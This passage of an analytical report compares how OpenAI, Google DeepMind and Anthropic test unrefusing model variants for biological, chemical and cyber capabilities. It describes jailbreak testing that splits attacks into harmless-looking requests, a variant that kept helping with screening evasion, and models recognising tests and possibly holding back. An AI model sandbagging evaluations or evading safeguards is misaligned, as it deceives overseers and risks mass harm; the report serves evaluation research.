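Some of the difference may be chance, because with about 200 held-out measurements, an R² of around 0.4 has a sampling error of roughly 0.05, as large as the gap on SHP2. As with the helpful-only GPT-5, the model may also have lost some skill when OpenAI made it, or come from a different checkpoint.

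For SHP2, OpenAI used the higher of the two scores in its results table, so it doesn't have to assume the helpful-only model is the most capable.

The small gaps also suggest that these tasks contain little that Astra would refuse. Predicting how a change affects a human protein is ordinary research, and the viruses in the co-evolution test infect only bacteria. Astra refused far more on the High tests, but OpenAI did not report a helpful-only score for them, so it seems to have used its helpful-only model where refusals affected scores least.

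The same reasoning applies to the virus-shell test, for which OpenAI's written account gives no separate helpful-only score. The omission is less serious because a model is unlikely to refuse a routine gene-therapy problem. The score would still have been useful, since Astra came closer to the warning level on this test than on any other Critical test.

### What OpenAI withholds about the helpful-only model

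OpenAI describes the version behind these scores as "a new helpful-only model" without explaining what is new about it. This could be a newly made variant of Astra, a variant made by a new method or a separate model from the same family. OpenAI's more general phrase, "a helpful-only version of the model", makes a variant of Astra more likely, but does not identify the checkpoint it started from or how close that checkpoint was to the release.

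OpenAI also does not describe how it removed the refusals. It may have trained them away, as it did with gpt-oss, left out some of the safety training, or changed a setting. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for high-risk situations, and GPT-Rosalind-6 shows that the same weights can also refuse less. If OpenAI used such a setting, the helpful-only model would have exactly the same knowledge as Astra, whereas retraining could have removed some of it. OpenAI gives no refusal rate for the helpful-only model, so readers can't check how well the method worked.

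The card's account of elicitation is also incomplete. OpenAI lists the tools for some of the Critical tests, such as web search for the virus-shell test and specialist biology models for the co-evolution test, but does not state time limits, token limits or the number of attempts. As in July, it describes supporting software and prompting only in general terms.

These omissions matter most for SHP2 and cell entry, where a better-equipped model might improve its predictions by testing many statistical methods on the examples it has.

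### What the Critical tests leave out

All four of OpenAI's tests for a Critical rating measure novel design, which is only one of the five main obstacles to developing a novel biological threat that OpenAI identified in a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. The other four are creative ideation, help in the laboratory, operational help and laboratory automation. Their absence from the tests is a larger gap in OpenAI's evidence against a Critical rating than the missing details about the helpful-only model.

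Low scores on design don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, because that definition also covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. An expert could use specialist software for the predictions and rely on Astra for ideas, planning and troubleshooting. In its decisions on its Mythos models, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who probe for those abilities. Refusals would interfere most with tests of those abilities, so a helpful-only model would be more useful there than on the prediction tasks.

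The tests may capture only part of what the models can do, even in design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without specialist biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by the later GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialist models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. An unreleased research model matched or beat specialist models on many design tasks.

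This is consistent with the low scores in the Astra card, because OpenAI set its warning levels well above what simple specialist tools achieve. On the virus-shell test, a basic use of the protein model ESM-2 scores 0.288, about half of Astra's score. So a model can be very useful for protein design and still score below the warning level. But the stronger internal research model matters for OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and testing Astra cannot show that the research model is below Critical.

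The two tests that OpenAI is retiring show that a low score can be misleading. On the protein-binding test, which has one correct answer in each set of five proteins, Astra and the helpful-only model both scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol. Random guessing would do better, so Astra was probably choosing several proteins or none, rather than choosing a single wrong one. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one binder.

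On the DNA-design test, Astra beat a freely available design program on 11.27% of the 550 tasks, far below the warning level of 90%. OpenAI retired this test because another AI model graded the designs, so a better score might only have shown that Astra had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

### Chemistry

OpenAI did not report a separate capability test for chemical weapons. It relied on its biological tests instead, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

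For the High threshold, this makes little practical difference, because OpenAI treats Astra as High in chemistry as well, and the safeguards for the category also cover toxins. The conclusion that Astra is not Critical in chemistry is much weaker. A model's ability to predict how proteins function or how viruses evolve is little evidence of its ability to design or produce a toxic chemical, and it could be much better at one than the other. Anthropic's small trial of Mythos 5 with chemists shows that a developer can study chemical capability directly.

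### SecureBio's results by checkpoint

SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of Astra, one with refusals intact and one "bio-railfree", as well as two versions with safeguards. The term "bio-railfree" suggests that OpenAI removed refusals only for biology. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the same helpful-only model it used in its own tests. For the capability tests, it switched off the classifiers.

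| Test | Refusing checkpoint | Helpful-only checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 57.8% | Not given | About 54% |
| VCT-v2, an updated version | 57.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | Not given | 66.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 59.2% | Not given | 67.6% |
| ReproBAIT, on rebuilding biological AI tools | Not given | 83% | 69% |
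| Evading DNA-order screening | Refused | 0.728 | 0.726, helpful-only |

The scores in the first four rows exclude refused questions, so a model can rank higher by refusing the questions it would have found hardest. SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.5 warns about this method. On two of SecureBio's knowledge tests, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5, and both refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Astra refused more than its predecessors on some of OpenAI's tests, so small differences between Astra and Sol are hard to interpret without refusal rates.

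The World-Class Biology score also shows how elicitation can affect a comparison. OpenAI first published 61.6%, but Infobae reports that the company lowered the figure to 59.2% on October 30 because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The correction widened Sol's lead from 6.0 points to 8.4. It also suggests that search added little to Astra's score on these questions.

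The Astra card gives Sol a score of 69% on ReproBAIT, which makes Astra's gain look large. In July, OpenAI reported 85% for Sol's railfree version. The two scores are not comparable, because the 69% covers the six tasks that SecureBio used for both Astra and Sol. OpenAI also does not specify which version of Sol scored 69%.

Only the helpful-only checkpoint could be used to measure Astra's ability on the DNA-screening test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the refusing checkpoint declined every request, even without classifiers. The helpful-only checkpoint's average score was practically the same as Sol's, but it produced the first response SecureBio had seen receive full credit for both strategy quality and avoiding detection. The reviewers doubted that response's efficiency and reliability, so it may not work well in practice.

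Both checkpoints also completed a protein-design task that no earlier model had completed within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power. Astra did so with its refusals intact, which is stronger evidence of ability than a helpful-only model's success alone, because it shows that ordinary refusals did not prevent the work.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests OpenAI used to assess High, the tests it used to assess Critical, and "additional informational assessments". These headings make it easier to see which results were meant to affect the decision.

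The decision did not change. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both new models are High in biology and chemistry. He notes that results fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical ones. He doubts that the models should be rated Critical, but is not confident.

OpenAI also began to explore some abilities that its September tests had left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. The third test, by Sequitur Research, uses harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated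 laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

EUREKA-Bench is the most relevant to the Critical threshold because OpenAI thinks open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. Bio-Probe is probably too small to support a decision. If each result provides one yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would often score 11 points above or below 50%.

Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. According to thezvi, Sequitur found large gains, while two leading experts found the model weak at coming up with threats. His best explanation is that the model recognized the tests and held back, deliberately or not. OpenAI did find more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The explanation also fits the difference in results, since Sequitur's harmless organisms gave the model less reason to hold back.

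A simpler explanation, however, is that the model may have improved at planning and tool use, which simulated laboratory work depends on, without any change in its knowledge of biology or its creativity. Testing a helpful-only model cannot show which explanation is right, because that model might hold back too. OpenAI could repeat the tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

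SecureBio found no clear overall improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored about 61% on both versions of the VCT, three points more than its predecessor, but did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Its railfree version scored 69.8% on evading DNA-order screening, down from 72.8%. On ReproBAIT, the railfree version achieved 77.9% to 106.6% of the published tools' performance, depending on the task.

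SecureBio's comparison isolates the effect of safeguards unusually well because all the variants came from the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. The four variants it plotted on the VCT scored between about 59% and 62%, so the safeguards made little difference to performance on the questions the variants answered.

On October 26, SecureBio received its first variant without biological classifiers, which refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test. In some cases, the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio warned that such help could still be useful for a harmful sequence, and reported the problem on October 30. By November 6, OpenAI had supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

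A refusal-adjusted score on this test would have risen to 100% in less than two weeks, even if the model's ability had not changed. The railfree version's 69.8% would have remained a usable estimate. SecureBio sent its first findings four days after receiving access and delivered its final report after 18 days, which was enough time for OpenAI to fix the refusals before release. The model's own refusals still matter because attackers may get around the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

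## Google DeepMind's safety reports for Gemini

In 2025, Google DeepMind published less than Anthropic or OpenAI about testing models that do not refuse. Its two main accounts of CBRN testing that year, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, do not name a helpful-only variant. Google came closer to disclosing such tests in October 2026, when it reported what an "unmitigated" version of Gemini 4 Argon might be able to do.

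### Model cards and safety reports

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), model cards provide "essential information" such as a model's limitations and safety performance, and Google may update them as the model changes. Google began putting full test results in separate safety reports fairly recently. In August 2025, it put its whole account of Deep Think's CBRN tests in the model card, but that November it published a separate 25-page Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

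The gap between model cards and safety reports has since grown. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Argon's model card has 14 pages and its safety report has 217. Someone who reads only the card will learn what Google concluded but little about how it tested the model.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

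A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". This partly answers the criticism, since publishing late is less serious than testing late. However, the spokesperson mentioned only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The later Deep Think card uses similar terms for tests of Google's general safety policies and describes its frontier safety tests separately. The reply therefore doesn't show that Google had finished its CBRN tests before release, although the spokesperson may only have been giving examples.

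Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card by April 17. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) was less critical. It rated Google's CBRN disclosure for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. The ratings are part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Neither Google nor OpenAI had published a human uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of the seven with such a trial.

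### Deep Think reaches the alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but could not decide without further study whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself.

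At the time, the CCL applied to a model that could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google tested for this in three ways:

- It asked multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks 100 times, shuffling the answers. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark.
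- It asked open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some answers were precise and potentially usable, but they didn't consistently get past all the main obstacles to an attack.
- Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on specific attack scenarios. They estimated that it gave substantial help at some stages, compared with searching the web.

Google says the expert probing, combined with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason for the alert. It had surveyed the experts on how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The card doesn't include their estimates or the level that would trigger an alert, so readers can't tell whether Deep Think barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

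Google ran the capability tests "without the mitigations that are now in place". This probably means only that Google ran them before adding extra protections in response to the results, because the sentence comes right after a description of those protections. In that case, the model may still have had its ordinary refusals. The phrase could also mean that the model had no refusal training, because Google counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as mitigations elsewhere in the card.

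Google reports that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions safely. If the tested version also refused harmless requests, Google may have underestimated the model's ability. This makes little difference to the alert, which Google issued anyway, but it could have affected the later decision about the CCL.

The tested version also differed slightly from the product in its prompt and server settings. Google did not believe these differences meaningfully affected the results.

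In response to the alert, Google released Deep Think with additional safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and the power to disable abusive accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the argument that these safeguards were adequate.

### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a wider range of CBRN evidence:

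| Evidence | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Used three outside benchmarks and shuffled the answers | Significant gains on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology; no significant change on the VCT |
| Open-ended questions | Asked single questions and fixed series of questions about attack scenarios | Mostly accurate answers, with little new information and too little detail to act on |
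| Expert probing | Sought help with each stage of an attack and compared it with what the internet offers | Minimal help, mostly saving time |
| Laboratory trial | Compared novices who used AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet | Preliminary results considered, but not published in the report |
| Outside chemical and biological tests | Probed the model on whole scenarios | Saved time for trained users; little or even negative value for others |
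| Outside radiological and nuclear tests | Ran a series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four levels |

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the alert threshold nor the CCL. It based this on experts' overall judgment rather than a single score. The evidence was broader than for Deep Think, partly because experts probed all four CBRN domains. Google had not asked Deep Think any open-ended chemistry questions and had left chemistry to outside testers.

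The laboratory trial could have been the most informative evidence because it measured novices' hands-on performance. Panoplia Laboratories ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and helped pay for it. Google cites the trial in support of its conclusion but gives no effect size or number of participants. The trial also used an older Gemini model, so even a clear finding that the model didn't help novices would be weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

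### Why Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger an alert

Oddly, Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August but Gemini 3 Pro did not in November, even though the newer model did better on LAB-Bench and about as well on the VCT. Google moved to version 3 of its framework between the two assessments, and described that version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

The new CCL covers attackers with medium as well as low resources. That change alone would make it easier for a model to reach the threshold, but the CCL also requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google says its assessments now focus more directly on expected harm in the real world than on capability in isolation.

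A good argument for this change is that a model can answer difficult virology questions without helping a novice get through months of laboratory work. But estimates of expected harm depend on assumptions about who would attempt an attack and where they would fail, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that these estimates are "highly uncertain". Under the new definition, the same test scores could support quite different conclusions.

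Google does not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold, and it does not publish the new CBRN threshold as a number or a list of conditions. The change in definition probably explains more of the different outcome than any loss of ability, since the benchmark scores did not fall. Google could have made this clear by assessing both models under both versions of the framework.

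The report also settles the open question about Deep Think, saying that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It doesn't describe that analysis, so it's unclear whether Google gathered new evidence or reinterpreted what it had. It also doesn't say whether Google used the old or new definition of the CCL.

The practical effect was limited because Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But an alert is less useful if people can't tell why it stopped. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind explicitly allows itself to adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

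### Refusals in the Gemini 3 Pro tests

Google doesn't mention refusals in its account of the CBRN tests or say whether the tested model had refusal training. Its nearest statement is about the outside tests, whose results it calls a "helpful baseline against which we can anticipate how safety performance will improve" as it adds further mitigations. This suggests that the testers had a version without some of the final safeguards, but Google doesn't say which.

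This omission matters because of the kind of answers Google wants Gemini to give. Its safeguards, which may include fine-tuning, are supposed to prevent responses that help with an attack "in a concrete way" but allow responses that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In the tests, Gemini 3 Pro gave mostly accurate answers that lacked detail and added little to what was already on the web. A capable model with this safety training could give the same kind of answer, so the tests may partly have measured the training rather than the model's knowledge.

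Some evidence suggests that Gemini 3 Pro really did lack ability. The experts found that it often failed to give correct multi-step instructions, and safety training explains errors less easily than missing details. The model's answers about nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable, so any safeguards did not block everything. Google also ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every domain and found none. But these checks could miss vague answers caused by safety training, because a model that gives them isn't necessarily trying to fool a test.

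The multiple-choice scores have a similar problem. Google reports the proportion of correct responses, which would be a raw score, with refusals counted as wrong, if the total includes refused questions. LAB-Bench mostly covers ordinary laboratory work, while the VCT covers virology, which a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse to discuss. Refusals could therefore explain why Gemini 3 Pro improved on LAB-Bench and not on the VCT, but so could a lack of progress in virology.

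Other companies' results don't show whether refusals affected Gemini's scores, because their models' refusal rates on SecureBio's knowledge questions varied widely. Google could resolve this by publishing the number of refusals next to each benchmark score.

### Checkpoints and elicitation

Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and based its CCL decision on those results. It then compared that version with the final one on general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning, and found no material change in capability. As a precaution, it also ran a limited set of CBRN tests on the final version.

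The general comparison is weak evidence about biology because a model can gain specialized knowledge without getting much better at coding. The extra CBRN tests were a better check, but the multiple-choice scores are the only results Google attributes specifically to the final version.

Using an earlier version could also have been an advantage. If Google saved it before the last stages of safety training, it may have refused less than the final model. But the report doesn't say which training that version had completed.

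Google also says little about elicitation. It says it designed the open-ended questions to draw out the model's abilities, and that the experts tried to extract useful information. In the CBRN section, Google doesn't mention web search, specialist biology software, thinking time or a limit on attempts. It gives several of these details for its cyber tests, including the number of attempts at each challenge (75), so it could probably give them for biology too.

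### What outside testers received

Google says independent specialists chose their own methods and that their findings informed the CCL decision. The specialists tested the earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. The CBRN section refers to them only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell who they were or whether one group or several did each set of tests.

Google doesn't say whether it reduced refusals or switched off filters for these testers, but it emphasizes that their results were consistent with its own. This agreement is useful if both groups could get full answers from the model. But the results would also have agreed if both groups had used a version that withheld information in the same way, and then the second set of tests would have added little. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving SecureBio a railfree version of the launch candidate.

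The outside testers of Deep Think found that the model was good at distilling complex questions but made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Those results were interim, and Google said testing would continue. The Deep Think card also does not name the testers or describe any access they had to a version without refusals.

### What Google added for Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that none of the company's models had yet reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and that Google would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

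Google was less confident about Argon three months later. thezvi quotes the executive summary of the model's safety report, in which Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including the CBRN level for biological information. This is a stronger warning than Google gave for Gemini 3 Pro, but it is much less clear than Google's earlier label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it.

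"Unmitigated" is also ambiguous. Google's framework counts safety fine-tuning as a mitigation, so an unmitigated model should be much like a helpful-only one. But the wording of the executive summary would also fit if Google had tested a model that refused some requests and estimated what it would do without those refusals.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 12 pages to CBRN capabilities, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has a general section on elicitation and separate CBRN sections on outside testing and deliberate underperformance. It also assesses Argon against the new Tracked Capability Level. A separate, later chapter examines how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests and resist jailbreaks, which helps readers distinguish what the model can do from what Google prevents it from doing.

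Longer reports did not always present the evidence more clearly. thezvi often could not tell what the published scores meant and found the table of thresholds confusing. He also reports that Argon recognized that it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to Argon's safety and security on October 13, the date of the model card. Google had begun offering the model to selected cyber defenders at the start of the month. Those defenders and Google's internal teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026). That version might still refuse dangerous questions about biology.

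Help Net Security also reports that internal and external red teams tested the safeguards against CBRN misuse. Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, but the article does not say which version the government received.

### Carbon and Neon

Google announced two stronger Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, within about seven weeks of Argon. Public statements about their CBRN risks focus on safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's and that Google ran external cyber benchmarks on Carbon "without guardrails", but it gives no biology results.

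*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next model on November 18. Google says that Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Even with the same protections, the more capable of two models could pose a greater risk when those protections fail.

A version of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list with entries up to November 5 includes Argon but not Carbon, even though selected cyber defenders could already use Carbon. Google's framework may explain Carbon's absence, because it allows the company to skip a full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. That exception would not cover Neon, which Google offered to developers and paying subscribers.

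The framework also lets Google rely on an assessment of an earlier version. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it would reassess a later version if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second condition, that the improvement could materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A more capable model may therefore not need a full reassessment if Google thinks the existing safeguards are still enough.

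This saves work when Google releases models only weeks apart. But Google may use Argon's assessment to justify releasing several later models, so any weakness in how it tested Argon without refusals could affect those decisions too.

### Reasons for withholding details

Google has a good reason to keep some CBRN information private. In the Deep Think card, it withheld details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". Publishing which stages of an attack the model helped with most would show attackers where to use it, and listing the remaining gaps would show them what other help they needed. This concern applied to Deep Think because the experts had found that it gave substantial help at some stages.

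thezvi attributes the vague description of Argon's safeguards to trade secrets. Google may also be vague for security reasons, since attackers could use a detailed account of the filters to look for ways around them.

Neither reason explains why Google left basic facts about the Gemini 3 Pro tests out of its report. In *Gemini 3*, thezvi complained that Google repeatedly "hides the football", meaning it withholds key information or makes it hard to understand. He did not believe that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem, so he objected to the quality of the disclosure rather than the model's release.

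Google partly accepted this criticism when it explained why the Argon report was longer, writing that managing the risks of increasingly capable models "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". Google could also disclose, without revealing any of its threat scenarios, whether the version it tested had safety fine-tuning and how often that version refused, as OpenAI did for the retrained gpt-oss.

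## Cyber testing in all three developers' cards

Anthropic and OpenAI used helpful-only models for biology testing in their September 2026 cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but neither company attributes any cyber capability score in those cards to a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind doesn't either in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Version named for the cyber tests | Decision |
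|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Final model, "with safeguards off" | Tier 1, the lower of two risk tiers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Only "Astra" | Critical, the higher of two thresholds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Final version for the older challenges, only "Gemini 3 Pro" for the newer ones | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

### How refusals affect cyber scores

Refusals usually cause less trouble in cyber tests than in biology tests, because most cyber tasks are also ordinary security work. Security professionals look for flaws in the software they protect and write exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) to show that a flaw is serious. Developers want their models to help with this work. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, refused none of its cyber tasks.

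The same overlap makes refusals a weak defense, because a user can split an attack into requests that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public form of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the testers asked for things like fixes, tests and explanations of a type of flaw, all of which its policy allows. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, but in each case a weaker model had to supply the critical attack steps.

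A single refusal can affect the result of a cyber test more than that of a biology quiz, where each refusal affects one question. In many cyber tests, the model works as an agent for hours, and one refusal near the end can turn an almost complete attack into a failure. If a model has a 1% chance of refusing at each step of a 100-step task, it will get through without a refusal in only 37% of runs. With five attempts, the chance that at least one is free of refusals rises to 90%. Repeated attempts help much less if the model always refuses at the same point, such as when it becomes obvious that the task is an attack.

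It's also hard to correct the score afterwards. Counting a stopped run as a success would assume that the model could have completed every remaining step, and testers can't always tell whether a model refused to continue or was unable to.

Anthropic used a partial remedy on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, depending on how far the model gets towards a full exploit. In half of the runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 points with this prompt and 11.80 without it, so stopping early seems to have lowered its score by about 0.8 points. Anthropic does not say how many of the stops were refusals, and the prompt might not overcome a firm refusal.

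### Two uses of "no safeguards" in the Mythos 5.1 card

In one short section of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes two different models in almost the same words. It writes that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and, in the next paragraph, that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". The rest of the card shows that Mythos 5.1 is not the helpful-only version, but a reader could easily conclude from this section that it is.

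| Version | Classifiers | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Strict | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers | Looser | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 in the cyber capability tests | Off | Yes |
| Helpful-only snapshot | None | Removed |

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests without its classifiers or any product instructions. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. A helpful-only model would comply with most of these requests. In one test, Mythos 5.1 helped with the messaging for a social-media campaign but declined to write a posting schedule that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices.

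Anthropic also counts refusal training as a safeguard in *Redeploying Fable 5*, which lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among the defenses that Fable 5 launched with. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 has at least one safeguard.

The confusing wording probably did little harm to the cyber results, because refusals seem to have barely affected them. In a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, so it refused at most five times. Fable's classifiers consistently blocked the work in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests. Mythos 5.1 therefore did work that Anthropic considers too dangerous for the general public, and on tasks of this kind it behaved much like a helpful-only model.

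In the cyber part of the card, Anthropic uses a helpful-only model solely as an automated attacker. The attacker makes up to 400 calls to a protected model, trying to get help with tasks such as stealing data or deploying ransomware. A model that refused to write attacks would not simulate a criminal well.

### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1

Anthropic's cyber tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations "completely and autonomously", develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was in Tier 1 but approaching Tier 2, and that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability".

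The card gives these results for three recent models:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: full exploits | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: trials with at least a crash | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top scores | 17 | 13 | 4 |

Refusals could hide the most ability on OSS-Fuzz, which covers about 830 starting points in open-source software. The model has to find a flaw by itself and then turn it into an attack, so a model that found the flaw but declined to go further would get only partial credit. The three models found flaws about equally often but differed widely in how often they took control of the program. Mythos 5.1 more likely lacked the skill than refused, because it almost never held back on Firefox, though refusals could also produce this pattern.

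In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, and it left out the browser's process sandbox, a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. Both choices made the test easier, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that the model could break into almost any copy of Firefox.

A larger weakness in the case for Tier 1 is that the four capability tests measure only whether a model can find or exploit individual flaws. Tier 2 describes whole operations, in which the attacker must also move through a network and avoid losing access. Mythos 5.1 could be much better or much worse at such operations than its exploit scores suggest, and running the same four tests on a helpful-only version would not have shown which.

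Anthropic considered the scores high enough to justify blocking potentially harmful offensive cyber work in Fable 5.1, and it did not rely on the Tier 1 conclusion when it chose safeguards. On most of Anthropic's products, blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports no separate cyber scores for Fable.

Anthropic again decided against Tier 2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the new model had essentially saturated ExploitBench and made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attack scenarios and comes closer to the Tier 2 definition. He asks which results would have changed Anthropic's mind, as he did about biology. The question is harder to dismiss for cyber, because tests can show objectively whether an attack worked. Anthropic could announce in advance how many full operations a model must complete to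 reach Tier 2.

### What "safeguards disabled" means for Opus 5.5

For the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also tested whether its models could find 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled", according to Help Net Security. The difference is about 152 vulnerabilities.

The article doesn't define "safeguards disabled". The phrase most likely means that Anthropic switched off the classifiers around Opus 5.5 and left its refusal training in place, as it did when it tested Mythos 5.1 "with safeguards off". That would also be the fairest comparison, since Mythos 5.2 has refusal training too. But the phrase could refer to a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5.

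If Opus 5.5 could still refuse, some of the 152 vulnerabilities might be ones it declined to look for, and the gap would overstate the difference in ability. Refusals probably explain few of them, because Anthropic lets even ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test of over-refusal on sensitive topics. Memorization could matter more, because either model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the published vulnerabilities.

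### OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help or carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra is at this level but doesn't specify which condition it meets.

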